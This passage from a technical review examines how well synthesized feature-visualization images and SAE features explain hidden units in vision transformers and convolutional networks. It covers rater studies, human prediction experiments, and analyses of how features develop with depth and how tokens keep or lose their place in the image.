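Other methods search for a text prompt instead of an image. DiffExplainer (Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model that generates images from text. In the version that Zhou and colleagues tested, the prompt is "photo of" followed by five artificial words. The search adjusts the vectors of these words until the generated images activate the unit strongly. DEXTER (Carnemolla and colleagues, 2025) searches for real words.

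Zhou and colleagues object that such a search can find only images that some prompt can produce. This may be enough for an ImageNet class, which has a name, but a hidden unit might respond to a particular mesh or curve that text can't describe precisely. In their test on one SAE feature, DEXTER's best image had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached high activations, but its images often showed different things from the photographs that activate the same features most. Zhou and colleagues have a competing method, and may not have tuned DEXTER or DiffExplainer as well as their own.

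### What the raters compared

For the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues chose 100 SAE features with high activations and made four images per feature with each method. The six raters, two of them AI models, described what the four images in a set had in common and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the concept appeared. They weren't told which method had produced the set.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
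|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The published human averages are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. These match the averages of the first three people only; with all four included, the averages are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79. Every rater put EnergyDPS first, but among the people its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 to 2.55 points. Four people are too few to say how large the advantage would be for other viewers.

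The baseline may also differ from the published MACO method. Zhou and colleagues describe MACO as optimizing pixels directly and expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization". If they tested a different method, the activation of 16.5 reported earlier for MACO came from that method.

The study uses the same vision network as the researchers' pilot with neurons, so the network is almost certainly convolutional. Its feature maps match the third stage of ConvNeXt-Large, which has 27 blocks with 768 channels, enough to include the "layer 25" on which the researchers ran extra tests. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about transformer units.

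As in the residual replacement study, the ratings measure whether the images have a clear common subject, not whether that subject activates the feature. Zhou and colleagues roughly matched the methods for activation, with averages of 16.20 for EnergyDPS, 16.51 for MACO and 15.34 for DiffExplainer, so the EnergyDPS images aren't just attractive pictures with little effect on the network. Even so, the activation may come from only part of each image.

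### Does the content come from the unit or from the prior?

Fel and colleagues avoid learned priors. A generative model has learned what dogs look like, so if a unit responds only to fur, the model may add a head and legs, and the viewer can't tell which parts the unit responds to. *VITAL* raises the same objection. MACO's prior is much weaker, because average magnitudes contain no outlines. If a MACO image shows a recognizable head, the head's shape must have come from the search through the vision network.

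Zhou and colleagues reply that every method has a prior. Using a penalty R(x) amounts to assuming that an image's probability is proportional to exp(−λR(x)), so using a total variation penalty, for example, means assuming that images are smooth. On this view, a good model of natural images is better than a crude one. They also argue that natural images are a suitable medium for the explanation, since people can read them and the vision network learned from them.

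They have some evidence that the unit shapes their images, and that the diffusion model isn't just producing its usual ones. For one feature, they measured the distance between sets of guided images and a set that the model produced without guidance. Guided images with average activations of 6.17, 10.28 and 16.17 were 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 away from the unguided set, while two unguided sets were only 0.32 apart.

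Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports the opposite side. They guided images with both an SAE feature and a written description of a shark. Four of the images had nearly the same feature activation, between 16.1 and 17.7, but matched the description to very different degrees and differed greatly in content. Zhou and colleagues argue from this against text guidance. But it also shows that very different images can activate a feature almost equally, so the activation determines only part of the picture, and in EnergyDPS the diffusion model determines the rest.

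They also replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on photographs of faces. One automated score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above the MACO baseline's 0.42, and another barely changed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the result and that one should interpret the images relative to the prior. Most of the 100 features presumably have nothing to do with faces, yet images from the model trained only on faces scored nearly as well, which shows how little such scores can reveal about content.

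VITAL uses no generative model, but its prior could be more misleading than that of EnergyDPS when someone compares two units. EnergyDPS uses the same diffusion model for every unit, so a consistent difference between the images for two units must come from the units. VITAL gives each unit its own reference photographs, so a difference between two images may come from the photographs. When the researchers added 20 photographs of other classes to the 50 references in a test on ResNet-50, the share of images that CLIP recognized on its first guess fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet-50 still recognized 99.9%, so its classifications did not reveal that the content of the images had changed.

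VITAL addresses this problem with relevance weighting. For agaric, a kind of mushroom, images of the class score showed the whole mushroom without the weighting, but only the cap and a characteristic colour with it, which suggests that the network doesn't use the stem for its decision. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between images that people understand easily and images that are faithful to the network. They made their ViT images without relevance weighting, so these may include parts, like the stem, that the transformer doesn't use.

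Methods with weak priors, on the other hand, can produce pictures full of repeated fragments. Such a picture may contain only features that activate the unit, but it's of little use if nobody can interpret it. Readers can also mistake an artifact of the search for something the unit responds to. Fel and colleagues present MACO as only a first step towards more realistic images, to be used alongside other methods of explanation.

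One could separate what the unit contributes to an image from what the prior contributes by making images of the same unit with several priors, all at the same activation. Whatever appears in every image probably comes from the unit. One could then erase each part of an image and measure how far the activation falls. Zhou and colleagues used two diffusion models, which would allow a comparison of priors, but they report only quality scores for it.

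This matters particularly when comparing transformers with convolutional networks, because a strong prior can make pictures from different networks look alike. With VITAL, CLIP's first guess was right for 56% to 68% of the images, depending on which of the five networks they came from, and the two ViTs had the highest and lowest figures. VITAL may be showing that the networks have learned much the same things about each class. But the reference photographs came from the same source for every network, which would make the pictures similar even if the networks relied on different parts of the photographs.

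## Do the images help people predict what a unit responds to?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to tell which of two new photographs activates it more. Asking people to do this is a stricter test of a synthesized image than asking them to rate its clarity. By this test, synthesized images help people understand the hidden units of convolutional networks, but photographs usually help more. For the hidden units of ViTs, none of the experiments below shows how much synthesized images help by themselves, because participants saw either photographs alone or several kinds of picture at once.

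### The two-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test people's predictions about hidden units rather than a network's final decisions. Its units were whole channels of GoogLeNet, averaged over all positions.

The participant sees nine images that strongly activate a channel on one side of the screen and nine that activate it as little as possible on the other. In the centre are two photographs, one from those that activate the channel most and one from those that activate it least. For a channel that responds to black and yellow patterns, these might show a wasp and a grey harbour. The participant picks the photograph that belongs with the strongly activating images, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. Guessing gives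 a score of 50%.

The images at the sides, called reference images, are either all synthetic images (made with the method from *Feature Visualization*) or all photographs. The two images in the centre are always photographs.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesized images and 92% with natural exemplars. Without reference images, they were correct in close to 50%. They were more confident with exemplars than with synthesized images, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthesized images and 91% for exemplars. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Scores were slightly higher for channels the researchers had picked because their images looked easy to interpret than for random channels, but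 the difference was not significant.

The exemplars may have an unfair advantage because they are photographs, like the two images in the centre. Borowski and colleagues argue that the test should use natural images because people mainly want explanations of how a network treats them. That is a good reason to use them, but a participant can also succeed by matching dogs with dogs, without knowing whether the channel responds to fur, ears or the grass that dogs often stand on. High scores with exemplars therefore don't show that participants know what causes the activation.

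### Covering part of a photograph

The supposed advantage of synthesized images is that they separate the cause of an activation from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by changing the two images in the centre. Both now showed the same photograph, which activates the GoogLeNet channel strongly, but a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered a different part of each copy. In one copy the square lay where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it lay where the activation stayed highest. If a channel responds to dogs' heads, for example, the participant should choose the copy in which the head is still visible.

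Each group of 50 online participants saw nine strongly activating reference images, with the kind of image varying by group, and a control group saw none. The table shows the share of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors where the paper's text gives one.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% ± 3 |
| Synthesized images | 67% ± 4 |
| Natural exemplars, a mixture of both kinds, or exemplars blurred except for one patch | 66% to 67% |

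The synthesized images helped, but no more than the alternatives. A mixture of five exemplars and four synthesized images gave no clear gain over either kind alone, so they didn't complement each other, at least in this task. There are other good reasons to show both.

Some of the participants' success probably had little to do with the reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object gave 63% correct answers, as did always choosing the copy in which the square covers the area with less contrast. Participants who saw the synthesized images did only about four percentage points better than these rules, which can be applied without the images.

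The experiment is better evidence against a large advantage of synthesized images than against a small one. With a margin of four points, it could easily miss a difference of two or three. The task may also have held the scores down. Participants tended to do worse when the two squares changed the activation by similar amounts, and a square of fixed size often can't cover exactly the part that matters. Even the two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. The study also covered only 18 units, two in each of nine layers, and people's performance varied widely from unit to unit.

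### Nine networks, but no synthesized images for ViTs

In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues went back to the original test, with two different photographs in the centre, and ran it on nine networks. Seven are convolutional: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and three versions of ResNet-50. One ResNet-50 was trained on class labels, one on captions (as CLIP is), and one to resist adversarial examples. The other two networks are Base-size ViTs, one trained on class labels and one on captions.

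The study is much larger than its predecessors, with over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on 767 units. Of these responses, 76,000 passed all quality checks. In the main comparison, 30 people judged each of 84 randomly chosen units per network. In the convolutional networks, the units came from convolution layers, normalization layers, and the outputs of blocks with skip connections (for GoogLeNet, the last layers of its blocks). For the ViTs, the researchers used only the feedforward layers, as Ghiasi and colleagues had done.

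Participants saw synthesized images for the seven convolutional networks but only natural exemplars for the two ViTs, because the researchers objected to the noise added in the ViT recipe. They conclude in a section heading that feature visualizations are less helpful than exemplars "for all models", but they compared the two only on convolutional networks.

Participants shown exemplars were right in roughly 80% of trials for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which is almost a decade older, and ConvNeXt and the ViTs scored somewhat lower. But most of the differences between networks were not significant. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten points, the smallest they considered important in practice. A decade of progress in accuracy does not seem to have made single units much easier to understand, but the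 results are not precise enough to rank networks that are only a few points apart.

Exemplars were more useful than synthesized images for all seven convolutional networks. The researchers had checked that the synthesized images activated each unit at least as strongly as any photograph, so weak activation can't explain the difference. The synthesized images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more useful than those from any other network except GoogLeNet, but less useful than the ResNet's own exemplars. GoogLeNet may have had an advantage, because the settings that the researchers did not adjust for each unit came from earlier work that had tuned them on GoogLeNet.

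When participants saw exemplars, their confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for almost all networks. When they saw synthesized images, this was true for at most two networks, so they had little sense of when those images had led them to a wrong answer.

In the standard version of the test, the photographs come from the two extremes of a unit's activations. The researchers repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its caption-trained version with less extreme photographs. Even with photographs at the 99th percentile, which activate the unit more than 99% of others do, scores with exemplars dropped sharply and scores with synthesized images fell almost to 50%. The reference images, which show only the extreme, were little help to people in judging photographs just below it.

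One possible explanation is that the extreme photographs form a separate group with a different subject. But Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units, and each distribution had a single peak with smoothly falling tails. This makes a separate group less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two subjects can produce overlapping ranges of activation.

### Class images from a ViT

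Fel and colleagues showed people synthesized images from a ViT in a study of their method, MACO. They recruited 191 participants and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each participant saw either images made with the Fourier recipe, MACO images with the transparency map, MACO images without it, or no images. All participants answered questions about VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

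The units were the output scores for 19 ImageNet classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot. Each person completed 57 trials, one for each combination of class and network. As in the 2021 experiment, participants chose between two copies of a photograph with a square over different parts. In one copy, the square covered the place that mattered most for the class score, and in the other, it covered an object of another class or a less important part of the same object. The researchers first placed this second square where it lowered the class score least, as in 2021, but it often fell on the background. In a pilot of that version with 42 people, even those who saw no reference images chose correctly 83% of the time.

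The analysis compares the odds of a correct answer, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Compared with no images, MACO raised the logarithm of the odds by 0.92 without the transparency map and by 0.69 with it. If someone is right 60% of the time without images, their odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. MACO without the map would multiply these by exp(0.92), or about 2.5, which gives odds of about 3.8 and a score of 79%. The score would be 75% with the map and 66% with the Fourier recipe, though the Fourier recipe did not differ significantly from no images. Both versions of MACO were significantly better than the Fourier recipe, and adding the map made no significant difference.

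Participants did worst on the ViT. Their log-odds of answering correctly were 0.49 higher for ResNet50 and 0.35 higher for VGG16. For example, a score of 60% on the ViT would correspond to 71% on ResNet50 and 68% on VGG16.

This does not show that the ViT's images were less informative, because the figures are averages over all four groups, including the people who saw no images. Fel and colleagues chose a statistical model in which the difference between networks is the same in every group. A model that let the images help more for some networks than others fitted about equally well after a penalty for its extra complexity (criterion values of 11481 and 11482). The ViT could have been harder to predict for another reason. For example, covering a patch may change its class scores in ways people don't expect, whatever images they have seen.

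The results also don't carry over to hidden units. A participant who recognizes a peacock in the reference images only has to find the copy in which more of the peacock is visible. A feedforward neuron may respond to something that has no name, and its MACO image may be much harder to read. The study does show that the choice of method affects the score, so a poor result for a ViT with one kind of image can't be attributed to the network alone.

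### What people score with uninformative images

The two-choice test has a flaw that affects comparisons between networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants can sometimes answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. In one trial from the 2023 study, it's hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common, but the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. A participant can answer by rejecting the photograph that resembles the weakly activating images. Three participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues had said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

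To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues repeated trials for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, replacing the photographs that activate the unit most with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000. They kept the weakly activating images. The mid-ranked photographs contain little or no information about the unit, so anyone who relied on them alone would score 50%.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
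|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |
| Score in the 2023 study, with exemplars | 83% | 80% |
| Difference | 23 points | about 26 points |

Participants scored above 50% for both networks, but considerably more so for ResNet-50. In the original scores, ResNet-50 was three points ahead of the ViT. After subtraction of the new baselines, the ViT is ahead by three or four points. (Colin and colleagues give its advantage over the baseline as 27 points, presumably from unrounded scores.)

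Subtraction is not the only reasonable correction, and another one gives a tie. Suppose that people recognize what the unit responds to in a share k of the trials and answer these correctly, while in the rest they do as well as with uninformative images, with a score of b. Their total score is then

p = k + (1 − k)b,

and therefore

k = (p − b)/(1 − b).

This gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464 = 56.9% for the ViT. The two corrections differ because ResNet-50 has a higher baseline, which leaves less room for improvement.

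Chance could also account for the reversal. In a pilot for the 2023 study, the scores of single units had a standard deviation of 15 points. If the same is true here, an average over 84 units has a standard error of 1.6 points. Adding the uncertainty of the two baselines gives the corrected difference a standard error of almost 3 points, nearly as large as the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the ViT's units are easier to understand, though it does show that a three-point lead in the raw scores isn't evidence that ResNet-50's are. Borowski and colleagues had warned in 2020 that their test couldn't be used to judge how well such images help people compare different networks.

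The flaw matters less for comparing synthesized images with exemplars, because that comparison is made within one network. Participants might still find it easier to reject a photograph when the weakly activating images are photographs too. But the second experiment of 2020 included a version with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Even without this shortcut, participants did better with exemplars, scoring 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthesized image.

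### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong option. Participants either click on the place in a new photograph where they expect a feature to fire, or describe the feature in their own words. The units are SAE features from the last representation of six vision transformers. ViT-S/16 (the "Small" size) and ViT-B/16 were trained on class labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on captions. The other two are DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3.

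To test features that matter for classification, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and, for each one, selected the three features that contributed most to each model's prediction. Removing features that fired on more than 10% of patches left 545 to 1,305 different features per model. Testing many features a few times each was more reliable than testing a few features many times. In a pilot with 80 units, random subsets of 60 gave nearly the same average as the full set.

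For the clicking task, the correct answer comes from a heatmap made with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels that are cooler than the one the participant clicked on, and let m be the share that are cooler than the map's average. The localizability score is

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

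A click on the hottest pixel scores about 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. Suppose a feature fires only on a dog's nose, so 80% of the pixels are cooler than average. A click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the pixels then scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15/0.2 = 0.875.

Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.75 − m/2, which equals 0.5 only if half of the pixels are cooler than the average. For the nose feature, random clicks would average 0.35. The same percentile earns fewer points on a concentrated heatmap than on a spread-out one, so features that fire in a small area are at a disadvantage, and scores for the two kinds of feature are not fully comparable.

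The plausibility score measures how well a description matches crops from the nine photographs that activate the feature most, using CLIP text-image similarity. Descriptions paired with images of unrelated features have an average plausibility of 0.19. The agreement score measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, using a language model that compares sentences. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

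The results come from about 13,400 responses by 377 people. The table gives the models' localizability as a percentage. The paper reports medians for localizability, plausibility and agreement.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
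| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images only | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B/16 did better than the other four Base models on all three measures of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest localizability and agreement, so their confidence was a poor measure of understanding. This is a reason for caution about studies in which raters only say whether a unit looks interpretable.

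The size of the supervised model's lead depends partly on the heatmaps. Scoring the same clicks with a different method, HSIC, reduced ViT-B/16's lead over CLIP from 6.3 points to 1.6 and put ViT-S/16 behind both CLIP and DINOv3. ViT-B/16 remained first, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place. The choice of dictionary had less influence. A second SAE trained on each model reproduced only 50% to 84% of its features, but both supervised models stayed ahead on those features alone.

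The choice of features may also favour the supervised models. Their last representation feeds directly into an ImageNet classifier, so many of their most important features may represent an ImageNet class or a typical part of one. People can easily find these in ImageNet photographs. The other models were trained on different tasks and data, and an ImageNet classifier was added only afterwards. A test on earlier layers or other photographs might give a smaller gap.

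Colin and colleagues found that models whose features fire in smaller areas scored higher on both localizability (rank correlation 0.91) and plausibility (0.99). This makes sense, because a small hot area in the heatmap shows participants where to look. They found no significant correlation between either score and the models' accuracy on ImageNet or two other tasks, and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But they tested only six models, which is too few to show this. For example, the correlation between plausibility and image segmentation performance was −0.77, which is far from zero but not significant with so few models.

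None of these scores shows how much the synthesized image helped. For every feature, participants saw one MACO image together with nine exemplars and nine heatmaps. If all the heatmaps mark dogs' noses, a participant can click on the nose in the new photograph without looking at the MACO image. The study had no group that saw the same material without this image, so the image may have contributed a lot to ViT-B/16's score of 86, or nothing. This part of the study also included no convolutional networks, so it improves on the flawed test but doesn't repeat the comparison between architectures.

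### Does the network process synthesized images like photographs?

Photographs may help people more partly because networks process synthesized images differently. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to check this. If an image made for the "cat" output shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. At each layer, one can measure how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class, which sets the highest similarity one can expect, and for two photographs of different classes. The activations for a good synthesized image and a photograph of its class should be nearly as similar as those for two photographs of that class.

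In standard, unmodified networks, the synthesized images failed this check because the networks processed them largely along different paths from natural images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images, although they still consider it useful for analysing what is inside a network.

The conclusion seems somewhat too strong, because some difference is expected. If a synthesized image isolates the fur that activates a unit, it will leave out the paws, sofas and lawns in photographs of cats, so the units for those things will not activate. An image can therefore show a real cause of a unit's activation and still differ from photographs in many of the activations it produces. But the result weakens the case for trusting a synthesized image on its own. Different paths through the network can produce the same high activation,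 and an image that relies on a path photographs rarely use would not help anyone predict the response to a photograph. This fits the results of the two-choice test, in which participants always had to make predictions about photographs.

The difference in paths is an empirical finding. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a visualization is reliable requires considerable prior knowledge about the network. No guarantee is possible if nothing is known about the network.

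If we already know that a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, the image that activates it most (its own filter) determines how it ranks all other images. Without this knowledge, we learn only which image produces the strongest response. Two units can share that image and still rank every pair of photographs in opposite order, as long as all the photographs activate them less strongly. Showing several images, or adding weakly activating ones, gives us more known responses but still doesn't determine the responses to other images. Deep ViTs and deep convolutional networks are both far from computing a simple weighted sum, so we have no such guarantee for either architecture.

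People who can modify a network can also make its visualizations misleading while leaving its behaviour on natural images almost unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a promising way forward is to develop networks whose structure makes visualizations more reliable. Until then, using a visualization to predict how a unit responds to photographs its creator has not yet seen remains a better test than judging its appearance.

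## Do transformer features develop with depth and keep their place in the image, as in a convolutional network?

Transformer features develop from edges and textures to parts and objects, in roughly the same order as in convolutional networks. Most patches of a ViT also keep information about their own part of the image until late in the network. But a ViT has to learn this locality, and in many models a few patches lose it around the middle of the network and store information about the whole image.

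### From textures to objects

Ghiasi and colleagues arranged images of ViT-B/32 features by layer. Early layers showed edges and textures, deeper layers showed parts of objects, and the deepest showed whole objects. They concluded that ViTs specialize with depth much as convolutional networks do. Their examples show that such features exist at each depth, but not how common they are.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a more systematic check. The researchers labelled about 6,600 SAE features, 200 per layer in each of three ViTs, and sorted them into categories such as line, colour, texture, shape, object and position, plus categories for polysemantic and uninterpretable features. Low-level features such as colours were common in early layers, and object features were common in later ones. The pattern was similar in all three models.

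They also traced how features build on one another, using gradients to estimate each feature's influence on the next layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in layers 0 to 5 responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6, for round fruit by layer 8, and for Granny Smith apples in layer 9. In another case, colour contrasts in layer 0 fed a line detector in layer 1, which fed a curve detector in layer 2 and a more complex one in layer 3. Earlier work had found much the same steps in GoogLeNet.

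The curve detectors are the best evidence here because they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a photograph. The researchers drew synthetic images of curves at many angles and recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle. Every detector responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range.

The category labels are less certain because the researchers assigned them by judgement, using displays that included class names. Those names may have made late features look more like objects. The survey covered 6,600 features at 200 per layer, which works out to 11 layers per model. Each model has 12 blocks, so the survey probably leaves out the output of the last one.

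### Are early transformer features more global?

Zhu and Cangelosi accept that both kinds of network specialize with depth, but they describe ViT-B/16's features as dispersed and global even in shallow layers. They suggest the ViT forms holistic, semantically rich representations earlier than convolutional networks do. Their intermediate images stop at layer 5, so they can't show whether objects appear in later layers.

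The images are also weak evidence that the early features are global. The objective sums one coordinate over all tokens, so a pattern that covers the whole image scores highest even if the unit responds only to the texture within each patch. The dots, lines and stripes from the first two layers look like such textures. MobileNet's images also often repeat a motif across the frame.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from their use of single residual-stream coordinates. The residual replacement study instead used learned directions in the residual stream of a ViT-B/16, and found that early features mainly detect patterns within single patches. But the two groups used different kinds of picture, so we can't tell how much of the diffuse appearance comes from using single coordinates.

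Unlike Ghiasi and colleagues, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) found no object-related features in the higher layers of ViTs, and suggested that a ViT may not need class-specific features to classify images. They compared networks trained on ImageNet using several new visualization techniques, which they report produce better images than earlier methods in both qualitative and quantitative tests. They found that ViTs preserve image detail with minimal loss, while convolutional networks discard most of it. Both kinds of network were biased towards texture, and ViTs seemed more biased towards local textures.

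Taken literally, the claim about objects conflicts with the shopping-cart neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues found in the last layer and with the Granny Smith feature in layer 9. Object features may still be hard to see in the representation as a whole. If the residual stream carries fine detail almost to the end, an image that reflects the whole stream could show mostly detail, even though some neurons or directions represent objects.

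### The same order at a different pace

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared layers without making images of their features. Suppose the matrix X has one row per photograph and one column per coordinate of some layer, with each column's average subtracted, and Y is the same for another layer. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is in its linear form

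CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ)).

Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar two photographs are at that layer. CKA is 1 if the similarities at both layers are the same apart from overall scale. Rotating the coordinates by R leaves XXᵀ unchanged, because XR(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so CKA doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream.

By this measure, the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled about the lowest quarter of a ViT's. The rest of the ResNet resembled roughly the next third of the ViT, and the ViT's final third did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet. A ViT's early and late layers were much more alike than a ResNet's. So Zhu and Cangelosi may be right that a ViT gets further in its first few layers, although one ViT block does more than one convolutional layer.

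Access to distant patches contributes to this difference. Raghu and colleagues ordered the attention heads in a ViT's first block by how far across the image they attend, and compared the output of different groups of heads with that of early ResNet layers. The similarity fell steadily as the heads attended further away.

### Why local activation maps are surprising

The gravel neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues found in layer 5 of a ViT fired on almost all the rocky patches and not on the lizard. A ViT doesn't have the small receptive fields that keep a convolutional network's activation maps local. By layer 5, every patch has had several opportunities to collect information from every other patch, so the lizard's patches could have contained information about the gravel around them and the neuron could have fired there too.

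Raghu and colleagues confirmed that the lowest layers of a ViT have some attention heads that attend locally and others that attend to distant parts of the image. They also found that all heads in the highest layers attend across the image. When they trained the larger ViTs on ImageNet alone, the lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate.

The residual stream may explain why tokens keep their place in the image, because attention adds to a token without replacing it. Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖, where z is a token and f(z) is what a layer adds to it. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the ratio for patch tokens was higher in the second half of the network, so these tokens changed relatively little there. They also computed which pixels most affect the token at the centre of the image. After the addition, the token depended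 strongly on its own patch, far more than the attention output alone did.

Ghiasi and colleagues tested whether features are local, meaning that the activation at each patch depends on that patch's own content. For each feature, they took the photographs that activate it most and called a patch active if its activation was above 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and counted how many patches stayed active. Suppose 100 patches each have an activation of 0.8. If each activation depends only on its own patch, covering 40 patches leaves 60 active. If each activation instead reflects an average over the image, covering 40 patches could lower every activation to 0.48, leaving none active. In every layer except the last, the number of active patches fell in proportion to the share covered, as expected if the features are local.

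This is good evidence about typical patches, and it's stronger than the activation maps alone, since a feature can fire at one patch because of something in another. But a few exceptional patches would hardly change the curves.

### What happens in the last block?

The shopping-cart neuron in the last layer activates fairly evenly across the whole photograph. Ghiasi and colleagues suspected that the last block spreads information about the entire image to all tokens, and they tested this by manipulating ViT-B/16 in two ways, without retraining it.

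| What the classifier reads | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token, normal network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| CLS token, kept apart until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| One patch token, average over patches | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| One patch token, best patch | 80.16% | 95.65% |

To isolate the CLS token, they let the patches attend only to one another in blocks 1 to 11. Before block 12, they inserted a CLS token computed by running the network with no patches, so it was the same for every photograph. The token could therefore get information about the photograph only from the patches in the last block. The accuracy of 78.61% shows that a single block can collect most of the information needed for classification.

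This experiment doesn't show that the normal network works this way. Keeping CLS apart raised the error rate by about a third, from 15.80% to 21.39%, so the earlier exchange between CLS and the patches has some use. The ratios that Raghu and colleagues measured also suggest an earlier start, because layers add relatively little to CLS in the first half of the network and much more throughout the second half. However, a large change to CLS doesn't necessarily add information about the class.

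For the second manipulation, Ghiasi and colleagues left the network intact and applied the final classifier to each patch token instead of CLS. The classifier was right 75.75% of the time on average, even though a corner patch may contain only sky or floor. The patch with the highest accuracy over the validation set reached 80.16%. The last block must therefore write class information into nearly every token, in a form that a classifier trained only on CLS can use.

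Ghiasi and colleagues interpret this as learned global pooling. Many convolutional networks average each channel over all positions just before the classifier, and the last block of the ViT seems to have learned a similar operation. They also conclude that all tokens contain roughly the same information after that block. This doesn't follow from the accuracies, because tokens that agree about the class may still differ in other ways.

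### The disagreement with Raghu and colleagues

Raghu and colleagues found that patch tokens stay localized even in a ViT's final block. They used CKA to compare each token with every patch of the input image. Tokens from the interior were most similar to their own patch, while tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. Positions in a ResNet's final block were much less distinct. The linear classifiers they trained on single tokens of a ViT-B/32, using ten photographs per ImageNet class, did poorly at higher layers.

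They also trained a ViT without a CLS token, which averages all its patch tokens for classification as a ResNet averages over positions. Its tokens were less localized, and single tokens from its highest layer classified well. Part of the apparent difference between architectures therefore comes from how the network produces its answer. Ghiasi and colleagues found this mixing of information across tokens in a ViT with a CLS token, so it doesn't require averaging during training.

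The two groups studied different models. Raghu and colleagues mostly used ViTs trained on JFT-300M, a much larger dataset than ImageNet. Also, classifiers fitted to only ten photographs per class may miss information that a fully trained classifier can use.

The findings also contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose each final token is the sum of a vector g, which describes the whole photograph and is the same for every patch, and a vector ℓₚ, which describes patch p. A classifier that responds to g will work on any token. Each token will still be most similar to its own patch under CKA, because only ℓₚ differs between tokens. The last block could therefore add global information without erasing the local information. Applying both tests to the same ViT would show whether it does.

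### Patches that store global information earlier

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that some patches lose their local information well before the last block. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, 2.37% of output tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. These outliers began to stand out around layer 15. They usually appeared where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a plain background, so little information was lost when the token was used for something else.

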